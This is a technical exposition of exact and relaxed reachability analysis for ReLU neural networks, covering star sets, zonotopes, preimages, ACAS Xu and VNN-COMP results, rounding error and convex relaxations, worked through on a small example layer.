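Vallin and colleagues describe in more detail what happens when a layer has as many neurons as inputs, d of each, and its weight matrix is invertible. In that case there is exactly one point x₀ where all the pre-activations are zero. Let a₁, …, a_d be the columns of W⁻¹. Every input can be written in one way as

x = x₀ + λ₁a₁ + … + λ_d a_d,

and its pre-activations are simply (λ₁, …, λ_d), because Waᵢ is the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. ReLU replaces the negative coefficients with zero. We can make the same replacement in the input space first, with the map

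π(x) = x₀ + max(0, λ₁)a₁ + … + max(0, λ_d)a_d,

and apply the affine map afterwards:

max(0, Wx + b) = Wπ(x) + b.

The points where every neuron is on form a cone with its tip at x₀. The map π sends the whole space onto this cone and leaves every point already in it unchanged.

In the worked layer, x₀ = (−0.5, 0), a₁ = (−1/2, −1/3) and a₂ = (−1/2, 1/3). The top left corner of the square has λ = (−1, 2), so π moves it to x₀ + 2a₂ = (−1.5, 2/3). The affine step then gives (0, 2), the correct output. The moved point lies outside the square, so the decomposition describes a map on the whole space and can move points out of a bounded input set.

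Vallin and colleagues call π a projection because applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. π usually differs from the nearest-point projection onto the cone. The point of the cone closest to (−1, 1) is (−17/13, 7/13), about (−1.31, 0.54). The two maps agree if the rows of W are perpendicular to one another, since the vectors aᵢ are then perpendicular too.

The signs of the λs divide the space into 2ᵈ full-dimensional sectors. The sector where every λ is positive keeps its dimension. Every other sector has at least one negative λ, which π sets to zero, so the sector collapses onto the boundary of the cone and from there onto the boundary of the orthant. For a layer with ten inputs and ten neurons, 1,023 of the 1,024 sectors collapse.

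The image of the whole space is the entire nonnegative orthant, because any u ≥ 0 is the output at x = W⁻¹(u − b). The layer in the worked example therefore maps the plane onto a quarter-plane, a single convex polyhedron, even though it maps the square to a non-convex set.

If all the layers of a network have invertible square matrices, we can move every affine map to the end. For two layers with affine steps A₁ and A₂ and cone projections π₁ and π₂, the composition is

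A₂π₂A₁π₁ = A₂A₁(A₁⁻¹π₂A₁)π₁.

The map in brackets is again a projection onto a cone, now in the input space. The whole network is a sequence of such projections followed by one affine map.

If the rows of W are linearly independent, the description also works for a layer with fewer neurons than inputs, with one added step. Such a layer first projects the input orthogonally onto the row space of W, which does not change the pre-activations.

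If a layer has more neurons than inputs, its image cannot fill an orthant of the output space, because the image of a d-dimensional space consists of pieces of dimension at most d. For example, the earlier layer (max(0, x), max(0, −x)) sends the line onto two half-lines rather than the quarter-plane. It also sends different inputs to different outputs, which shows that an extra neuron can preserve information that another neuron discards.

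A non-invertible square matrix causes a similar problem. In the variant of the worked layer with z₂ = 2z₁ + 0.5, the image of the whole plane is the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 0.5) together with a half-line starting at (0, 0.5), again much less than the quarter-plane.

### Preimages and decision boundaries

Where a layer collapses a sector, many inputs share one output. For an invertible W, the inputs that produce a given u ≥ 0 are W⁻¹(u − b) minus any non-negative combination of the vectors aᵢ for which uᵢ = 0. The coefficients can take any non-negative value because ReLU sets every negative λᵢ to zero. The dimension of the preimage is therefore the number of zeros in u.

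In the worked layer, the output (0.2, 0.2) comes only from the input (−0.7, 0). The output (0, 0.5) comes from a ray that starts at (−0.75, 1/6) and leaves the square at (0.5, 1). The output (0, 0) comes from a sector of the plane, and this sector contains the right edge of the square.

For any layer and any polyhedron Q = {u : Cu ≤ e}, the preimage is the union over all patterns of the polyhedra

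{x : (I − 2D)(Wx + b) ≤ 0, CD(Wx + b) ≤ e}.

In the worked example, the preimage of the half-plane u₁ + u₂ ≥ 1 within the square is two triangles joined by a segment. With only the first neuron on, the condition becomes z₁ ≥ 1, which holds in the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (−1, −1/3) and (0, −1). With only the second on, it holds in the mirror image of that triangle, at the top left corner of the square. With both on, it becomes x₁ ≤ −1, which holds only on the part of the left edge between the two triangles. With both off, it becomes 0 ≥ 1, which is impossible.

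Preimages also describe how a classifier divides its inputs. Suppose a classifier has one hidden layer, with an invertible matrix, and its final score is v₁u₁ + … + v_d u_d − 1. The decision boundary, where the score is zero, separates the class with positive scores from the class with negative scores. A set J of "on" neurons contributes a piece of the boundary exactly when at least one vᵢ with i in J is positive, since otherwise the weighted sum can't reach 1. If m of the weights vᵢ are negative and the others positive, 2ᵐ of the 2ᵈ possible sets J contribute nothing, so the boundary has 2ᵈ − 2ᵐ pieces.

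Vallin and colleagues prove that this count holds outside special cases. They also prove that such networks have only d different decision boundaries up to an affine change of coordinates. The second result follows because rescaling the coordinates of u turns every weight into 1 or −1, and then only the number of negative weights matters. That number ranges from 0 to d − 1, since a boundary exists only if some weight is positive.

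For the worked layer with score 2u₁ + 2u₂ − 1, both weights are positive and the boundary has three pieces. Inside the square, the pieces are a vertical segment at x₁ = −0.75 from x₂ = −1/6 to x₂ = 1/6, and two longer segments from its ends to (0.5, −1) and (0.5, 1).

Collapse also prevents later layers from separating inputs of different classes that π maps to the same point, because those inputs produce the same activations. In the worked layer, this would happen if the corners (1, 1) and (1, −1) belonged to different classes.

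### Leaky ReLU, max-pooling and other piecewise affine functions

The proof of the theorem works the same way for every continuous piecewise linear function (as defined in the last section), not only ReLU. Liu and colleagues describe such a function as a conditional affine transformation, meaning a list of linear conditions, each with its own affine map.

Leaky ReLU is max(γt, t) for a fixed γ between 0 and 1. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by γ, so the matrix for each pattern has γ instead of 0 for each neuron that is off. This matrix is invertible, so each piece keeps its dimension. With γ = 0.1, the worked layer sends the bottom left corner of the square to (2, −0.1) instead of (2, 0), and the two segments become thin quadrilaterals. The image has area 1.245, compared with 0.5 under ReLU and 12 before the activation function.

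The image is still not convex. It contains (2, −0.1) and (−0.1, 2) but not their midpoint (0.95, 0.95), whose coordinates sum to more than 1. Leaky ReLU is still a proximity operator but no longer a nearest-point projection, because applying it twice multiplies negative numbers by γ² rather than γ.

Antal and colleagues also cover hard tanh, which in its standard form replaces numbers below −1 with −1 and numbers above 1 with 1. It is the nearest-point projection onto the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ. Each neuron has three cases instead of the two for ReLU.

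They also include the unit step, which jumps from one constant value to another. A layer of such neurons has only finitely many possible outputs, so its image is also a finite union of polyhedra. But the pieces must keep their strict inequalities, as the earlier example of such a neuron showed. If the pieces are not constant, a jump can make the image fail to be closed. For example, the function equal to t for t < 0 and to t + 1 for t ≥ 0 sends the real line to the numbers below 0 and those from 1 upwards, a set that does not contain its limit point 0.

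Max-pooling, common in networks that process images, replaces a group of k numbers with the largest. It has k cases, one for each number that could be the largest. In the i-th case, zᵢ ≥ zⱼ for every other j, and a linear projection drops the other coordinates and outputs zᵢ. Pooling the two pre-activations of the worked layer cuts the square along the line x₂ = 0, since z₁ − z₂ = −3x₂. Each half maps onto the interval [−1.5, 2], so this interval is the whole image.

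Max pooling over a single group always gives an interval when the inputs form a polyhedron, but several groups together can give a non-convex set. For example, suppose a layer computes (x, 0, −x, 0) from a single input x, then pools the first two numbers and the last two. The output is (max(0, x), max(0, −x)), which traces two half-lines meeting at a right angle as x ranges over the real numbers.

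The number of cases multiplies across groups, as it does across neurons. Pooling a 28 × 28 image in non-overlapping 2 × 2 blocks gives 196 groups with four choices each, or 4¹⁹⁶ combinations, a number with 119 digits.

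## Ways to store and propagate the sets exactly

The exact algorithm from the last section repeatedly applies an affine map to a polyhedron, cuts the result with a half-space for each unstable neuron, and tests whether each piece is empty. How much computation each operation takes depends on how the program stores the polyhedron.

A polyhedron can be stored by its inequalities or its generators. A face lattice lists every face of a polytope, from its vertices and edges up to the polytope itself, and records which faces contain which. A zonotope is the image of a cube under an affine map. A star set is the image of any polyhedron under an affine map, stored as the map and the polyhedron. A hybrid zonotope is a zonotope with linear equations and some variables that can only be −1 or 1, so it can describe a union of polyhedra.

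| Representation | Affine map | Cut by a half-space | Test for emptiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality description | Costly: needs elimination unless the matrix is invertible | Cheap: adds one inequality | One linear programme |
| Generator description | Cheap: multiplies each point and direction by the matrix | Costly: creates new points, many of them redundant | Free: an empty set has no points |
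| Face lattice | Cheap: multiplies each vertex by the matrix | Moderate: crosses only true edges, but must update every affected face | Free: an empty set has no vertices |
| Zonotope | Cheap: two affine maps in a row are one affine map | Impossible in general: the piece is usually not a zonotope | Free: a zonotope is never empty |
| Star set | Cheap: changes only the stored map | Cheap: adds one inequality to the stored polyhedron | One linear programme |
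| Hybrid zonotope | Cheap: changes only the stored map | Cheap: adds one equation and one variable | Costly: may have to try many combinations of the two-valued variables |

### Vertices, faces and zonotopes

When a set is stored as a list of inequalities, the affine map is the step that takes the most computation, because eliminating variables can make the list grow exponentially. According to *NNV*, affine maps and conversions between inequalities and vertices are the main reasons its polyhedron method is slow.

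When a set is stored as a list of vertices, applying an affine map is easy but cutting the set is hard. In the worked example, the affine step gives the parallelogram with corners (−3, 0), (0, −3), (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Suppose we cut it along z₁ = 0 and keep the right-hand side. The segment from (2, −1) to (−1, 2) crosses the line at (0, 1), which is a corner of the new piece. The segment from (2, −1) to (−3, 0) crosses it at (0, −0.6), which is not a corner because this segment is a diagonal, not an edge. A program that stores only vertices has to work out which segments are edges, whereas a face lattice already lists them.

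A cube in n dimensions has 2n inequalities, 2ⁿ vertices and 3ⁿ faces, since on each face every coordinate is fixed at its lower bound, fixed at its upper bound, or free. For five inputs, these numbers are 10, 32 and 243, all small enough to store. For a 784-pixel image, only the inequalities are few enough to store. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) and *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks* (2023) both test their methods on networks with five inputs.

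A zonotope avoids this growth. It has the form

{c + Vα : −1 ≤ αⱼ ≤ 1 for every j},

so a cube in 784 dimensions needs only a centre c and 784 columns of V. The range of coordinate i is cᵢ plus or minus the sum of the absolute values in row i of V. In the worked example, c = (−0.5, −0.5) and V = W after the affine step, so z₁ lies in −0.5 ± (1 + 1.5), or [−3, 2]. No linear programme is necessary.

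Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, because replacing α with −α reflects each point through the centre. Cutting the parallelogram along z₁ = 0 leaves a triangle, which is not symmetric about any point. An exact method can therefore use plain zonotopes only until it reaches the first unstable neuron.

### Star sets

A star set replaces the cube with an arbitrary polyhedron:

Θ = {c + Vα : Cα ≤ d}.

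A star set stores the map α ↦ c + Vα and the polyhedron Cα ≤ d separately. Any polyhedron is a star set with c = 0 and V the identity matrix. Bak and Duggirala used star sets for large linear systems, and *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2019) later applied them to ReLU networks.

An affine layer y = Wx + b changes only the map:

W(c + Vα) + b = (Wc + b) + (WV)α.

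Cutting with a half-space hᵀx ≤ g changes only the polyhedron. Substituting x = c + Vα gives one new inequality in α,

(hᵀV)α ≤ g − hᵀc.

The ReLU of neuron i splits the star into two. The part where the neuron is on gets the inequality for zᵢ ≥ 0 and keeps its map. The part where the neuron is off gets the inequality for zᵢ ≤ 0, and entry i of c and row i of V become zero.

Before splitting, the program must check whether the neuron is unstable. It solves two linear programmes to find the smallest and largest values of zᵢ = cᵢ + vᵢα subject to Cα ≤ d, where vᵢ is row i of V. If the two values have the same sign, no split is necessary. *NNV* solves fewer linear programmes by first estimating the range of zᵢ from the ranges of the individual entries of α, as one would for a zonotope. The estimate may be too wide, but if it excludes a change of sign, the exact range does too.

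With stars, affine maps take little computation because the program never computes the inequalities of the image. It only substitutes formulas into conditions on neurons, as when computing a preimage. The number of variables α stays the same through all the layers, and a star gains at most one inequality per neuron. But a network with N neurons can produce up to 2^N stars.

### The worked example as four stars

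For the square [−1, 1]², take α = x at the start, with c = 0 and V the identity. The affine step changes the map to c = (−0.5, −0.5) and V = W and leaves the square alone. Both pre-activations range from −3 to 2, so both neurons are unstable. The two splits produce four stars:

| First neuron | Second neuron | u₁ | u₂ | Inequalities added to the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | −α₁ − 1.5α₂ − 0.5 | −α₁ + 1.5α₂ − 0.5 | α₁ + 1.5α₂ ≤ −0.5 and α₁ − 1.5α₂ ≤ −0.5 |
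| on | off | −α₁ − 1.5α₂ − 0.5 | 0 | α₁ + 1.5α₂ ≤ −0.5 and α₁ − 1.5α₂ ≥ −0.5 |
| off | on | 0 | −α₁ + 1.5α₂ − 0.5 | α₁ + 1.5α₂ ≥ −0.5 and α₁ − 1.5α₂ ≤ −0.5 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 | α₁ + 1.5α₂ ≥ −0.5 and α₁ − 1.5α₂ ≥ −0.5 |

The second star is the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0), although its stored polyhedron is a quadrilateral. A list of inequalities for the segment would be shorter, but finding it requires eliminating variables.

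Because α is the input, each star also records which inputs produce its outputs. Suppose again that outputs with u₁ ≥ 1.5 are unsafe. In the second star, this condition is α₁ + 1.5α₂ ≤ −2, which holds on the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (−1, −2/3) and (−0.5, −1). The first star contains no unsafe outputs, because adding α₁ + 1.5α₂ ≤ −2 to α₁ − 1.5α₂ ≤ −0.5 gives α₁ ≤ −1.25, which is outside the square. The other two stars contain none either, because u₁ is zero in both. The triangle, which covers 1/48 of the square, is therefore the complete set of inputs that violate the property. Testing might find a violation in this set but would not find the set's boundary.

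### The image as a projection that nobody computes

Star sets are an instance of a more general description, which uses all the variables of the network at once. For the worked layer, consider vectors (x₁, x₂, z₁, z₂, u₁, u₂) in six dimensions. If the first neuron is on and the second is off, the conditions on such a vector are

When a two-unit ReLU layer has its first unit active and its second inactive, the set of its inputs and outputs can be stored exactly as the linear constraints −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, z = Wx + b, z₁ ≥ 0, u₁ = z₁, z₂ ≤ 0, and u₂ = 0, where x is the input, z is the value before the ReLU, and u is the output.

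These constraints are all linear, so they define a polyhedron in the joint space. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, states the general theorem. Let P_π be the polyhedron for the activation pattern π of the whole network. A vector satisfies all the network's equations exactly when it lies in at least one P_π, because each neuron is on, off, or exactly at zero, where both cases apply. Projecting the union of the P_π onto the input and output coordinates therefore gives the network's graph, and projecting it onto the output coordinates alone gives the image.

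Most questions about the image don't require computing this projection. As before, solving one linear programme per pattern shows whether the network can produce a forbidden output. The maximum of cᵀy is also the same over P_π and its projection, since y is part of the longer vector. The description of P_π grows by only one inequality and two equations per hidden neuron, while its projection may need exponentially many inequalities.

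We get a star set from P_π by using the equations to write every variable in terms of the input. This substitution takes little computation, and star methods skip the computationally demanding step of eliminating the input itself.

Some tasks become harder without the projection. For example, to check that a set lies inside a polyhedron given by inequalities, we can test each inequality separately, but we have no such list of inequalities when the outer set is a star.

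### Residual connections and feedback

Many networks contain residual connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output to compute x + f(x). Storing the two terms as separate sets loses the information that both come from the same x, as separate ranges did for the pair (x, −x) in the first section. For X = [−1, 1] and f(x) = −x, the sum x + f(x) is always 0, but adding the sets X and f(X) gives [−2, 2].

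A star set keeps this information if the two terms share their variables. Here the input is α and the block's output is −α, so the sum is 0 for every α. If the output had its own variable β, the sum would be α − β, which ranges over [−2, 2].

The same thing happens in the worked layer if we add the first input to the first output:

x₁ + max(0, −x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) = max(x₁, −1.5x₂ − 0.5).

On the square, this ranges from −1 to 1. Adding the separate ranges [−1, 1] and [0, 2] instead gives the wider range [−1, 3]. To get the exact range, a program must apply every split to the stored input as well as to the output. Otherwise it could add an input from the region where the neuron is off to an output from the region where it is on.

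Control systems raise the same problem, because a controller's output depends on the state of the machine it controls and then changes that state. *NNV* describes a car with a network that adjusts its speed to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. When the equations of motion are linear, the car's state and the network's command are both functions of the same α's, so the tool can compute the exact set of states after each step. Its polyhedron method does not preserve this relationship between state and command, and the error builds up over time.

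### Hybrid zonotopes

A star method stores each piece of the image separately. One can instead store the whole union in a single system by adding a variable δ for each unstable neuron that can only be 0 or 1. For the first neuron of the worked example, whose pre-activation lies in [−3, 2], the conditions are

u₁ ≥ 0, u₁ ≥ z₁, u₁ ≤ 2δ, u₁ ≤ z₁ + 3(1 − δ).

If δ = 1, the second and fourth conditions give u₁ = z₁, and the first then requires z₁ ≥ 0. If δ = 0, the first and third give u₁ = 0, and the second requires z₁ ≤ 0. Gokavarapu proves that this encoding is exact whenever the bounds on the pre-activation are valid.

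Hybrid zonotopes use the same idea with values −1 and 1. The layer (max(0, x), max(0, −x)) on [−1, 1] has two unit segments along the axes as its image. One hybrid zonotope describes both:

u₁ = ½ + ½ξ₁, u₂ = ½ + ½ξ₂, ξ₁ + ξ₃ − β = −1, ξ₂ + ξ₄ + β = −1,

where each ξ lies in [−1, 1] and β is −1 or 1. With β = 1, the second equation forces ξ₂ = ξ₄ = −1, so u₂ = 0, while ξ₁ can take any value and u₁ covers [0, 1]. With β = −1 the roles are reversed.

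*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses hybrid zonotopes for recurrent networks. At each time step, a hidden layer in such a network receives the current output vector of the layer below and its own output vector from the previous step. Both vectors depend on the same initial state. Zhang and Xu combine them through their shared equations so that each pair comes from one initial state, as with the residual connection.

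One method builds a set of pairs (x₁, xₜ), where x₁ is the initial state and xₜ is the state at step t. Restricting x₁ to a set of initial states and projecting onto xₜ gives all the states the system can reach at step t. Restricting xₜ to a set of unsafe states and projecting onto x₁ gives all the initial states that lead to those unsafe states. Both projections take little computation because they only delete rows of the stored map.

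Each unstable neuron adds four continuous variables, one binary variable and three equations, so the description grows in proportion to the number of unstable neurons instead of doubling with each one. Questions about the set can still be hard to answer. With 50 binary variables, checking whether the set is empty may in the worst case require considering 2⁵⁰ combinations, although a good solver for mixed-integer programmes (linear programmes with some whole-number variables) rules out most of them early.

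Computing the exact range of each pre-activation requires solving two mixed-integer programmes, so Zhang and Xu use faster bounds that may be wider than the true range. The result is still exact, because the ReLU encoding remains valid on the wider interval. Zhang and Xu also let the user limit the number of two-valued variables, which gives an enclosure instead of the exact set. Their first example is a small network with one hidden layer of ten neurons.

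### The aircraft networks

The standard early test for exact methods was ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that replace a large lookup table and advise an aircraft on how to avoid another. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The aircraft property in the first section, with an intruder at least 55,947 feet away, is about these networks.

Tran and colleagues compared exact star sets with two other exact methods on 17 combinations of a network and a property. Star sets were on average about 19 times as fast as Reluplex, a solver that searches over activation patterns, and more than 70 times as fast as a method that stored polyhedra directly. Star sets and polyhedra both ran on 90 processor cores, so that comparison measures the effect of the representation. The true factor is higher than the measured one because the polyhedron method hit its one-hour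 limit in 7 of the 17 cases. Reluplex uses only one core, so its comparison with star sets also reflects the difference in core count. In the one case with a reported single-core time for star sets, they took 790 seconds and Reluplex took 653.

The number of pieces was far below the worst case. For one network with 300 neurons, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, the image consisted of 421 stars. Sixty of them reached the unsafe region for a property the authors chose. Once the image was known, extracting all the inputs that violate the property took about a second.

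The results depended strongly on the input set. Most of the 17 cases concerned property 3, which confines the inputs to a small box. In the 2020 paper on face lattices, which covers all 45 networks, the exact star method finished every network for properties 3 and 4, but only 14 for each of properties 1 and 2, which have much larger input sets. Reluplex finished 28 networks for property 1 and 43 for property 2. A larger input set makes more neurons unstable, and each unstable neuron can split every star.

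*NNV* later improved the star method and ran it on all 45 networks with four cores. For property 3 this took 1,371 seconds, compared with 28,454 for Reluplex. But ReluVal, which splits the input set and bounds the output on each part, took only 416 seconds to reach the same verdicts without computing the image. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), face lattices also outperformed the exact star method on these networks, and nnenum, a more heavily optimised star-set tool, verified all the ACAS Xu benchmarks in under ten minutes on a laptop.

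Networks that classify images were much harder to verify. Tran and colleagues tried to find how much every pixel in an image of one handwritten digit could change without changing the label. On a network with 140 neurons, the exact method proved robustness up to a change of 0.0058 per pixel and then ran out of memory. On four larger networks, with 250 to 4,000 neurons, it reached the one-hour limit.

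### Exact methods in 2025 and 2026

The difficulty of exact propagation depends less on the size of the network than on how many neurons are unstable, meaning that their inputs change sign over the input set. VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, is a benchmark in VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verification tools. Some of the benchmark's properties let only one pixel change. A star set for such a property has at most a few variables, however large the network is, and many neurons are stable. nnenum entered this benchmark in both 2025 and 2026. Exact propagation is harder when many inputs vary. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes the exact star method as often infeasible for high-dimensional systems or very large networks.

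*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The table shows the two leading tools and the other three that use star sets.

| Tool | Place out of 13 | Violations found | Properties reported as proved |
|---|---|---|---|
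| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 1,161 | 1,947 |
| NNV | 5 | 963 | 1,028 |
| n2v | 8 | 1,045 | 632 |
| nnenum | 11 | 695 | 683 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94 per cent of the problems. It uses a graphics processor to compute linear bounds on the output, and if these are inconclusive, it splits the problem in two and repeats (branch and bound). Enough splits can give a definite answer, but the program never constructs the image of the input set. Vibecheck combines star sets with similar bounds and its own branch-and-bound solver.

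These totals don't measure how far exact computation reaches. NNV first checks sampled inputs for a violation, then tries two kinds of enclosure, and computes exact star sets only if those fail and the network is small enough. NNV and n2v also include a statistical method with only probabilistic guarantees. nnenum entered only about half of the benchmarks and lost points for 58 answers that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that NNV came fifth and nnenum sixth out of seven, also behind α,β-CROWN.

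Computing the exact image is usually unnecessary for answering a yes-or-no question about one property. It is useful for finding the complete set of violating inputs and for checking many properties on the same input set, since the stars can be reused. It is also useful for measuring how much an enclosure overestimates the image.

### Rounding error

The theorems so far concern real numbers, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each operation. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0, while (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 gives 1. Two programs that add the same terms in a different order can therefore produce different outputs from the same network. Because there are only finitely many floating-point numbers, the outputs a computer can produce are isolated points rather than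 a union of polyhedra with the shapes described above.

This objection is fair and has two parts. The first is that the verifier itself rounds. If a linear programming solver wrongly reports that a piece is empty, the program discards real outputs. Gokavarapu's remedy is to check each such result separately in exact fractions. To prove that Av ≤ b has no solution, the solver supplies non-negative multipliers y with yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0, like those that earlier ruled out two pre-activations of 0.6 in the worked example. In d dimensions, d + 1 non-zero multipliers are always enough. If rounding has made the multipliers invalid, the check rejects them.

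The joint space also helps avoid rounding errors. Its equations contain the network's own weights, which are floating-point numbers and therefore exact fractions. After several layers, the map stored in a star contains products of weight matrices, which the program has already rounded.

An exact proof about the real-valued function f still leaves the second part of the objection: the deployed program computes a slightly different function, f̃. If we can show that each score differs by at most ε between the two, then

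ỹ₁ − ỹ₂ ≥ (y₁ − ε) − (y₂ + ε) = (y₁ − y₂) − 2ε.

A classifier whose real-valued margin is always greater than 2ε therefore gives the correct label in floating-point arithmetic as well. For a neuron with 784 inputs in 32-bit arithmetic, the standard bound on the rounding error is about 0.00005 times the sum of the absolute values of its terms. The ReLU adds no error, because taking a maximum involves no rounding, and it does not enlarge earlier errors. Later weight matrices can enlarge them, so ε has to account for every layer. Another approach is to round every bound outwards during the computation, as the tool PyRAT does on ordinary processors, though it computes enclosures instead of exact images.

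Outputs close to the boundary of a property still cause problems in practice. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by up to a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property and another could receive credit for refuting it. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers compute the output with one fixed version of a standard program. If that output misses the conditions for a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count against tools that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline verdicts reproducible, but that the verdicts still depend on the program that runs the network.

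## Enclosing the image in one convex set, and what is lost

Each unstable neuron can double the number of polyhedra in the exact image. A verifier can avoid this growth by replacing the union of these polyhedra with one convex set that contains it, called a convex relaxation. The verifier then applies the next layer to this set and encloses the image in the same way. In the common version described below, each unstable neuron adds three linear inequalities, so the description grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

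Let f₁, …, f_L be the layers, X the input set, and S₀, …, S_L sets such that S₀ contains X and each Sₖ contains fₖ(Sₖ₋₁). Every input x in X lies in S₀, and if its activations after layer k − 1 lie in Sₖ₋₁, then its activations after layer k lie in Sₖ. By induction, the network's output f(x) lies in S_L, so any bound that holds on all of S_L holds for every output. Albarghouthi calls an enclosure with this property sound and notes that composing sound steps gives a sound result.

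The guarantee works in only one direction. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a relaxation may add activations that no input can produce, but it must never exclude any that an input can produce. If S_L contains a point that violates the property, that point may be one of the added activations, so the verifier has neither a proof nor a counterexample.

### The triangle relaxation

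The affine step of a layer needs no relaxation, because it sends a convex set to a convex set. The loss comes from the ReLU. A neuron whose pre-activation x ranges over [l, u] has output y = max(0, x). If l ≥ 0 then y = x, and if u ≤ 0 then y = 0. In either case the neuron is called stable, and its output is linear in x on [l, u].

If l < 0 < u, the graph of the ReLU consists of two segments, one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and one from (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains both is the triangle with these three points as corners. Its third side joins (l, 0) to (u, u) and has slope u/(u − l), so the triangle is the set of (x, y) with

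y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The error is largest at x = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows any output up to −ul/(u − l). Both neurons of the layer in the worked example have l = −3 and u = 2, so their third inequality, y ≤ 0.4x + 1.2, allows an output of 1.2 at x = 0.

Some methods use cruder enclosures than the triangle. Interval methods use only the bounds x ∈ [l, u] and y ∈ [0, u], which give a box. Albarghouthi describes a zonotope method that uses the parallelogram λx ≤ y ≤ λx + u(1 − λ) for x ∈ [l, u], where λ = u/(u − l). For l = −3 and u = 2, the box has area 10, the parallelogram 6 and the triangle 3. The parallelogram is smaller than the box but includes negative outputs, which the box excludes, so neither is always better.

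The triangle's area is −lu/2 in general. When Zhang and Xu limit the number of two-valued variables, they rank the unstable neurons by this area and relax those with the smallest triangles.

Many fast verifiers replace the two lower inequalities with a single one, y ≥ αx, for some α between 0 and 1. Each neuron then has one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound. The verifier substitutes these bounds backwards through the layers until it has a linear function of the network's input. The minimum of this function over a box follows from the signs of its coefficients, so the verifier doesn't need linear programming. It can also adjust each α to improve the final bound.

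### Treating neurons together

The triangle relaxation handles each neuron separately, which wastes some of what the verifier knows. In the worked layer, z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1 for every input in the square. Adding the upper inequalities of the two triangles gives

u₁ + u₂ ≤ 0.4(z₁ + z₂) + 2.4 ≤ 2.8.

The true maximum of u₁ + u₂ is 2, at the output (2, 0). Taking the convex hull of the image of both neurons together recovers this value:

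| Enclosure of the outputs | Inequalities | Area | Largest u₁ + u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 ≤ u₁ ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ u₂ ≤ 2 | 4 | 4 |
| One triangle per neuron | as for intervals, and u₁ + u₂ ≤ 2.8 | 3.28 | 2.8 |
| Hull of both neurons together | u₁ ≥ 0, u₂ ≥ 0, u₁ + u₂ ≤ 2 | 2 | 2 |
| True image | not convex | 0.5 | 2 |

The triangle can lose precision even when only one neuron is unstable. On the unit square, the larger of two numbers is

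max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂),

and it is never more than 1. The difference x₁ − x₂ ranges over [−1, 1], so the triangle gives max(0, x₁ − x₂) ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. The resulting upper bound on the output is (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at (1, 1). Intervals give 2.

The missing inequality is y ≤ 1 − x₂, where y is the neuron's output. Adding x₂ to both sides gives x₂ + y ≤ 1, which is the correct bound because x₂ + y is the larger of the two inputs. The triangle cannot include this inequality because it relates y only to the difference x₁ − x₂, not to x₂ itself. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) tightens the relaxation of single neurons without grouping them, and its fast algorithm gives tighter bounds than triangles can.

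Using a different network for the same function would not avoid the problem. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) prove that no finite ReLU network that computes max(x₁, x₂) gets exact bounds from the triangle relaxation on every box of inputs. Their proof picks a point on the diagonal x₁ = x₂ near which every neuron either keeps its state or switches exactly on the diagonal. On a small box there, the one-neuron formula above gives bounds at least as tight as the network's. The formula's upper bound is still too high, so the network's is too. By contrast, for every convex or monotone piecewise linear function of one variable on an interval, some network has exact triangle bounds.

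Experiments had already suggested that triangles limited what verifiers could prove. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds possible when neurons are relaxed one at a time. These bounds did little to close the gap between what fast verifiers could prove and what attacks (searches for inputs that violate the property) could refute, so a better solver for the same relaxation would not have helped much.

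Treating all n neurons of a layer together brings back the original difficulty, because the best joint relaxation is the convex hull of 2ⁿ polytopes, one for each activation pattern, according to *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021). k-ReLU is a compromise that divides the neurons into groups of k and takes a hull for each group. For example, dividing 100 neurons into pairs gives 50 hulls, each of four polytopes.

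Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute joint bounds for only a few neurons, chosen by rules that other programs use to decide where to split. Adding this to the verifier Marabou let it solve 49 per cent more problems on networks that read handwritten digits, with 17 per cent less running time. (Their printed formula for the triangle has u + l in the denominator instead of u − l, which would mean dividing by zero for l = −1 and u = 1.)

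### An output that no input produces

Even the convex hull, the smallest convex set containing the image, can include points the layer cannot produce. In the worked example, the hull is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), which contains (1, 1) even though the layer cannot output that point.

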